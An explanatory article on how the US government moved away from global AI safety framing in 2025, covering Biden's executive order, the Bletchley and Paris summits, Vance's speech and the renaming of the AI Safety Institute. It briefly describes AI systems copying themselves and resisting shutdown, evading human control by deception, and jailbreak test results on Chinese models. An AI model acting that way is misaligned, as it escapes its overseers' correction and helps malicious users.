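# The United States' rejection of global AI safety framing in 2025

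## What was the global AI safety framing, and what part had the United States played in it?

During 2023 and 2024 the United States government described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to people everywhere, one that governments should manage together. In 2025, under President Donald Trump, the executive branch stopped describing it that way. Four acts marked the change: Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris in February, the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute in June, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July, and statements by American officials at the United Nations in September. Denying that a danger exists, refusing an international institution to deal with it, and merely dropping a word such as "safety" are decisions a government can make independently of one another.

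### Frames and threats

A frame is a way of describing a problem, including what the danger is, whom it threatens, and who should act. For example, a doctor may describe a polluted river as a health problem for the people who drink from it, which the town can solve with a filter. A diplomat from the country downstream may describe the same pollution as a wrong by one state against another, which calls for a treaty.

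In the global AI safety framing, advanced AI endangers people everywhere and governments should respond together. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how ideas about AI risk constrain governments, describes three competing camps. One warns of an AI apocalypse and wants global containment. Accelerationists see regulation itself as a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage. Critical scholars reject both visions of the future and point to the present harms of surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias.

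The global framing focuses mainly on two dangers, existential risk and loss of control. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. For example, terrorists could use an AI to design a pathogen that kills nearly everyone. Loss of control means that AI systems act without anyone being able to correct or stop them. For example, a program could copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its developers try to shut it down. Either danger can occur without the other. The terrorists' AI could be fully under their control, and the runaway program might cause no harm beyond the cost of the electricity it uses.

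In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and desecuritization is the reverse. For example, a president securitizes an epidemic by calling it a threat to the nation's survival and closing the borders on that ground. The thing under threat, here the nation, is called the referent object. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials can securitize an issue either through speech or by handling it as a threat in practice. According to the theory, security is a status people construct, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies this idea to AI. Scholars can therefore use the theory to show that a government treated AI as a grave threat, but not to determine whether the government was right.

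The response to a threat depends partly on the referent object, meaning whoever is said to need protection. Sears (2020) proposed a policy framework called "existential security", centred on the survival of humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on his later work to argue that people who speak for humanity tend to favour collaboration, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty, while people who speak for the nation favour power and defence. According to the post, Sears found that great powers that treat a common danger as a national security matter usually fail to contain it and often make it worse. That is a broad claim to rest on a set of historical examples. It also assumes that a government picks one referent object, but President Joe Biden's officials invoked both humanity and the nation, sometimes in the same speech.

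### From one sentence to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the danger that AI could cause human extinction. The signatories called reducing that danger "a global priority", comparable to dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, but leaders of Meta did not.

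This was a humanity-wide risk appeal, meaning a public call to all countries to act on AI in the name of humanity as a whole. The frame was incomplete because the signatories named the danger and implied that everyone alive was a possible victim, but the phrase "global priority" didn't specify who should act. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, filled that gap in the press release by saying that reducing the risk would "require global action" of the kind that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

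The United States was more guarded at first. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, convened by Britain in July 2023, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, discussed only misinformation, malicious cyber operations and responsible military use, at least in the summary of his remarks in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

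Biden went much further on 30 October 2023, when he signed executive order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order centres on the "dual-use foundation model", which it defines as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. The third example brought loss of control into American executive policy as a danger in its own right.

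Companies building these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests, including tests for self-replication. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

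Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute, to impose these requirements. At the signing he said that the government uses it "in the most urgent of moments", such as war or the race for COVID vaccines. According to the White House transcript, he also promised that companies would have to prove their systems safe before release. The order was weaker. Its section on these models required reports but gave no official the power to block a release. Still, the order was close to what securitization theory calls an exceptional measure, and its referent object was national, since the companies' tests were to show that there was no risk "to the American people".

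The order's international provisions were softer. Biden told the Secretary of State to lead work on "a strong international framework" for AI's risks and benefits, mainly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments and by developing common principles of regulation. He pledged to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The order also dealt at length with workers' rights, racial discrimination, privacy, consumer fraud and the recruitment of foreign talent, so catastrophic risk was one concern among many. Biden presented cooperation as a form of American leadership. Vice President Kamala Harris, introducing him, said that American companies led the world in AI and that America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can".

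Two days later Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. She first used the global framing, saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and that such threats "demand global action". Both examples involved people misusing AI; she did not mention machines escaping control. She then applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. AI safety, she said, had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. In the same speech she announced the founding of the US AI Safety Institute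 (AISI), which was to set standards for testing AI models.

Harris had a reasonable case. People whom an algorithm has already harmed have a claim on any government that professes to care about AI safety, and a politician who talks only of extinction will lose most of her audience. But "existential" distinguishes dangers from which there is no recovery, and it no longer does so if it also covers a cancelled health plan. The press noticed her broader use of the word, and the White House's own digest of the coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, lists the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". Her definition also tied the testing of dangerous models to the politics of bias and disinformation, on which Americans were far more divided.

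Harris went on from London to Bletchley Park, where the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", named "unintended issues of control" as one source of it, and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". It is the fullest official statement of the global AI safety framing, and it answers each of the three questions.

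The declaration is also cautious. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The governments listed bias, privacy and fairness among the issues they had to address, recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and left each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. They agreed to support a research network and to meet again, but took on no binding duties and founded no new body. Fewer governments took part in the practical work than agreed to the declaration. On the second day, a group of governments and AI companies discussed the testing of new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, nine other countries and the European Union among the participants, but not China.

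### The United States at the United Nations

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Introducing it, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke of the "existential challenges" of AI and said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. In *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, Harris (2024) repeated almost word for word a line from her London speech, that technology with global impact "requires global action".

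In the UN General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), member states resolved to close the digital divide between rich and poor countries and to use AI for the UN's development goals. They listed discrimination, damage to reliable information, invasion of privacy, accidents and malicious use as risks, but did not mention extinction or runaway systems. They also excluded military AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note from the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution creates no rules, no route to a binding treaty and no form of international governance.

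American diplomats spoke about survival in their speeches but negotiated a text about development. Consensus probably required this, since most member states have more to gain from technology transfer than from a debate about the frontier models of a few American and Chinese companies. China understood this too, and a few months later the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

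The Biden administration made its last major statement on global AI safety on 19 December 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI during the United States' month as president. He listed what Washington had done to mobilize "a collective response": safety commitments from American companies, the General Assembly resolution, guidelines on military AI that nearly 60 governments had joined, an international network of AI safety institutes launched the month before, and a treaty on AI and human rights that the United States had signed with the European Union and nine other countries. He added that Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed in November that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

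Blinken then asked the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". This is the boldest American answer in the record of 2023 and 2024 to the question of who should act. "Enforce" was a strong word to use before the Security Council, the one UN body that can impose binding obligations on states. But he did not say which norms he meant, and he had a month left in office. The dangers he described were cyberattacks, surveillance by repressive governments and weapons that malfunction and start a war. He did not mention extinction, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Council in a briefing that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". LeCun spoke at a meeting the United States had organized, and Blinken thanked him for the briefing, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The administration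 evidently did not think collective action required everyone to accept the gravest version of the danger.

Allies took the American role seriously. In the British statement at the same meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance. That is a fair description of the American role in the resolution and the network of institutes. It fits less well for the summits, which Britain started, and for the Security Council, where Britain had raised AI first.

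### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a general order cancelling many of his predecessor's actions. His stated reasons had little to do with AI. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he accused the previous administration of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every federal agency, and singled out diversity programmes and border policy.

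Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of the economy, national security and human flourishing, and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy. Meanwhile they were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda to match it.

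Trump's order gave AI policy a new framing, in which the danger was bad policy and biased software, America's lead was at stake, and the federal government should act by clearing obstacles. In the order, Trump neither mentioned nor denied that AI could cause a catastrophe or slip out of human control. He also did not mention cooperation with other governments, though he did not withdraw the United States from any international body.

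## What did Vice President Vance say in Paris, and what did he leave open?

Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025, nineteen days after Trump signed his order. He spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the summit. The speech was Vance's first foreign address, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

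Early in his speech, Vance said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "to talk about AI safety", which he called the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. This contrast sets the tone for the whole speech, which lasts about fifteen minutes and is transcribed in full in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Vance treated safety and opportunity as competing subjects for a meeting, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had covered both.

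### Four commitments

Vance began by promising that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in America with American chips, but insisted that the United States did not want to act alone. Harris had also claimed American leadership in 2023, but she meant leadership in building a global consensus, whereas Vance meant that other countries should buy and build on American technology.

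He then warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He complained about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. Neither law has much to do with catastrophic danger. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, though its first provisions had taken effect nine days before.

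Vance said that to create trust, countries needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules as such. He didn't say what such a regime would contain, or whether it could include any duty to test dangerous models.

Vance next pledged that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". His example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. This passage helps explain his hostility to the word "safety". Harris's definition of AI safety had included bias and disinformation, and people around Trump, including Elon Musk, had attacked it as "woke" for that reason, according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times report. Vance never said what he meant by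 "safety", so a listener could take him to be dismissing content moderation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities, or both.

Finally, he promised a "pro-worker growth path" in which AI would make workers more productive and raise their wages, and American workers would have a seat at the table in all major policy decisions. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about that fear were missing the point. This was the only danger he flatly denied in the speech. He credited Modi, who had spoken just before him, with a similar point about jobs. He did not address Modi's main appeal, quoted by Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards".

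### The dangers he named

The best-known line of Vance's speech comes at the end of a passage on energy, in which he criticised friendly countries for deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said; it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He did not argue that the worries about safety were false. But he assumed that AI is a contest that one country wins, and on that assumption any time spent on precautions helps a rival.

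He also questioned the motives of people who ask for safety rules, saying that those who demand the most aggressive regulation very often "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent. He named no company. Even if he was right about the motives, a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so governments would still have to assess the danger.

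Vance's most serious warning was about other states. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and spread propaganda. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and work with its allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He warned that countries that took cheap technology from such regimes were "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master", and reminded the audience of the Silicon Valley adage that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product. He did not name China, but few listeners can have missed the reference. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model for free the month before, and the share price of the American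 chipmaker Nvidia had dropped 17 percent.

Vance presented some uses of AI by hostile governments as a grave threat and promised strong measures in response, so in the terms of securitization theory he did not desecuritize AI. The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, was the people of the United States and its partners rather than humanity as a whole.

Vance did not mention extinction, loss of control, or the weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that Biden's order had singled out. He did refer to capabilities that "threaten all of our people," which might include such weapons, but he did not explain the phrase.

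Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and he counted AI among "other things that could be conceived of as dangerous". He was conceding that AI can do great harm, depending on who uses it. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, because a sword can't act on its own.

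### The caveat

A moment later he added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", and said the focus must now be on opportunity.

Much of the press left out this caveat. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Vance's promise not to "squander" the opportunity, which comes two sentences after the caveat, but not the caveat itself. Hallam omitted it too. The Financial Times reporters wrote that Vance "rejected the idea that caution was needed", which is too strong. He ranked caution below speed but explicitly said that some caution would remain.

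Still, the caveat committed the administration to very little. Vance did not say which safety concerns would remain or which agency would handle them. His sentence was compatible with continuing to test models for dangerous abilities under another name, or with ending the tests. He openly dropped "safety" as the heading for the subject, but he did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe or refuse to join any particular international body.

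### A statement without two signatures

On the same day dozens of governments endorsed a joint text with the title "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
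- innovation without concentrated markets
- good effects on work
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The practical steps were modest. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI", and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed that they would start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. UN members had already agreed to both in principle.

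The Paris text contains almost nothing about danger. It commends the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". In Seoul in May 2024, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris meeting. The Paris text contains no thresholds and no plan for developing them, as *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out.

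The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, with 61 signatories in CSIS's and 64 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Wildeford notes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that some other governments that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration didn't sign either, including Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Hardly anyone asked those four governments why they had not signed.

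Washington declined to explain why it did not sign the summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Other accounts come from people outside the administration or from reporters' summaries. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times' *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that the administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable". Both explanations fit what Trump and Vance were saying elsewhere, and both may be true. The day before the speech, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources who said the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft, which Biden's officials had helped to write.

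In these accounts, the Americans never objected to how the text treated AI safety. It contained little about safety, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of the General Assembly resolution that the United States had drafted a year earlier. The refusal is therefore some evidence of the administration's attitude to multilateral governance and to words like "inclusive", but very little evidence of its view of catastrophic risk.

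Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word in July, in answer to a question from another member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what exactly the government disagreed with. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which seems to conflict with the complaint that it was vague. The official reason is at least consistent with the text, which does not mention national security.

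Some of the people most worried about AI also wanted governments to refuse to sign. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and that Britain should strongly consider declining to sign if the Americans did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, called on countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. A country's refusal could therefore mean that it thought the statement went too far on global governance or that it thought the statement didn't go far enough.

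### How much of the change was French

France had taken "safety" out of the summit's name long before Vance arrived. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the decision on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast in July 2024, when Biden was still president and, as she remarked, nobody knew who would win the American election. Safety, she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She doubted that a summit about "red teaming or frontier models" would mean much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published the same month, Pouget (2024) urged Paris to hone its "alternative vision".

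According to *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), the official agenda had five themes by February, and the concerns raised at Bletchley came under one of them, "Trust in AI". Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". At the summit, Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment and promoted French nuclear power to data centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that researchers and companies that wanted to present work on security threats hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around Paris. The organisers gave a back room to the discussion of the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio had just published.

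Vance's speech cannot have removed catastrophic risk from the joint statement, because the text was written before he spoke. The leaked draft dates from 30 January, and on 7 February officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to delegations as the text for adoption, with only "a minor update in the title". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the final version identical to the leaked draft. The Americans apparently did not get the words they disliked removed either, since "inclusive and sustainable" stayed in the title.

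France still gave AI safety some attention. It had signed a declaration with China in May 2024 that covered AI safety, and a week before the summit it announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute. Macron also defended regulation in Paris after Vance had left, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

The French hosts had shifted the focus from danger to opportunity, and CSIS concludes that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with that shift. Vance went much further by attacking European rules, scorning "hand-wringing", and demanding that partners choose between American and Chinese technology. His speech also reversed American policy. Keegan McBride, who studies the geopolitics of AI at Oxford, called it "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration.

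### Relief and alarm

Advocates of light regulation welcomed the speech most warmly. R Street, a free-market think tank, praised it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed its government's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

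Company leaders were already in a similar mood. The day before Vance spoke, Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said "The biggest risk could be missing out". Sam Altman of OpenAI noted the "very different energy" compared with the earlier summits, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). These large incumbents, at least, were not using the Paris summit to demand regulation.

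Some people who did not share Vance's politics also welcomed the move away from the safety framing. A commentator for Tech Policy Press wrote "good riddance" to it, arguing that policymakers had been embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them, and had fallen back on the "malleable term 'AI safety'". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also welcomed the shift in *Expert Comment*. But they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance, a complaint Vance would probably not have made.

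Critics who feared catastrophe directed most of their anger at the summit. Bengio wrote that AI posed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the leaked statement's silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian that he felt as if he were living in a film in which people deny the existence of an asteroid they can see in the sky. He said the promising work done at Bletchley had been partly undone and "asteroid denial is back in full swing". "Denial" fits Bouverot's remark about science fiction better than it fits Vance's speech, which did not mention catastrophic risk.

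Dario Amodei's response was closer to Vance's position than the others were. In a statement published by Anthropic, he too called the summit a "missed opportunity". Vance could have agreed with his first demand, that democracies stay ahead in AI and control the supply of chips. But Amodei also wanted governments to address the use of AI to make biological and other weapons, the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems, and upheaval in the labour market. He asked them to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which by Vance's reasoning made him the kind of incumbent to distrust. He thought action was urgent because he forecast that AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Soon afterwards, in a podcast interview quoted by Reece (2025), he advised public officials to be careful what they said, because when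 people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the summit were "going to look like fools".

Others in Paris wondered what would happen to the institutions that Bletchley had inspired. CSIS reports widespread rumours during the summit that the United States would soon drop the word "safety" from its institute's name, and Britain dropped it from its own within days.

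## What changed when the AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety"?

The rumours about the American institute came true less than four months later. On 3 June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept testing American models for dangerous abilities much as AISI had, but it took on new duties abroad and its publications changed.

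### The institute before 2025

AISI was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff examine major new models before and after release, but it could not order a company to do anything. A wiki article, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, puts AISI's initial budget at $10 million and counts more than 280 members in its research consortium, including the major laboratories.

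Later that year AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. They mainly tested the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how easily users could get around the safeguards. AISI's main guidance document, which reached its second draft in January 2025, also covered the misuse of powerful models. Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a danger, but AISI had published little about it by the time he left office.

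In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with AISI as its first chair. The members, nine countries and the European Union but not China, wanted common methods for testing models. The network was a practical application of the global AI safety framing, since governments worried about the same dangers would also measure them in the same way. The same month, AISI formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments to test models for national security risks, so its work already served national as well as global aims.

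### The words NIST dropped in March

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of AISI's consortium a revised research agreement. According to Wired, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The report is plausible, since Trump's order of 23 January also used the phrase "ideological bias".

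But the agreement covered work by outside partners, not the institute's own tests of models. Wired also reported that NIST had stopped encouraging partners to look for discriminatory behaviour in models and to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. Harris had included both topics in the broad definition of safety she gave in London. Work on fairness and disinformation was therefore the first part of AI safety to be dropped. Wired did not report that NIST had told anyone to stop testing whether models could help people build weapons. In February, after Trump took office, AISI had even gained a new testing partner, the data company Scale AI.

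### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick justified the new name by saying that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this "somewhat contradictory language". The complaint also fits AISI poorly, because AISI had never issued a regulation. Lutnick gave no example of censorship, though he may have been thinking of the work on bias and disinformation.

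Much of the work that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigns to CAISI resembles the AI Safety Institute's. The centre would write guidelines on the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinate its tests with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It would stay within NIST.

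CAISI's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An evaluator can demonstrate such a risk by measuring, for example, how much better a novice does at a dangerous task with a model's help. The word "demonstrable" implies that some other risks are speculative, though the department did not say which. Loss of control was the obvious candidate in mid-2025, when most of the evidence for it came from experiments. The list was open-ended, but biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which Biden's order had also singled out, remained priorities after the name change.

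CAISI was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and to track the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". It would search adversaries' systems for "malign foreign influence" and for backdoors, hidden functions an attacker can trigger later. Vance had warned in Paris about this sort of danger in cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. Buying software elsewhere can protect a country from a foreign backdoor but not from an engineered pandemic, so the two dangers give governments different reasons to cooperate.

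Finally, CAISI would represent the United States abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This is the sharpest break with AISI, which had approached other governments to find common tests for a shared danger, whereas CAISI was to treat their rules as a possible threat to American companies. Dominating standards is an ordinary goal of industrial policy, because companies that already follow the method others adopt do not have to redesign their products. The goal is commercial, though a standard that serves it can also make AI safer.

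### Before and after

| | AISI, to January 2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST | NIST | None |
| Access to American models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, with Microsoft among the newer partners | Same method, more partners |
| Main dangers tested | Biology and cyberattacks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Small |
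| Guidance | Voluntary, mainly on misuse | Voluntary, on security, measurement and incidents | Wider |
| Federal partners | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and others | The same departments, OSTP and intelligence agencies | Small |
| Foreign models | No published evaluations | Repeated evaluations of Chinese models | New |
| International role | First chair of the network of safety institutes | Member of the renamed network; opposes foreign regulation | Large |
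| Budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | None |
| Staff | Small, with a permanent director | Small, with departures and no permanent director in late 2026 | Weaker |

CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a Granted AI blog post for grant seekers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who questioned him, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

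### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

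A second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, mainly measured how far China was behind. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the scores and expressed ability in points.

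DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 points, and the best American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On this scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as good. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

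The gap between the two estimates came from the choice of tests. On CAISI's private software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public benchmark of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90 and 96 percent. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favored American companies. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

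In July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like an American model released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity like one released four months earlier. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. It seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI added that people who run such a model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards.

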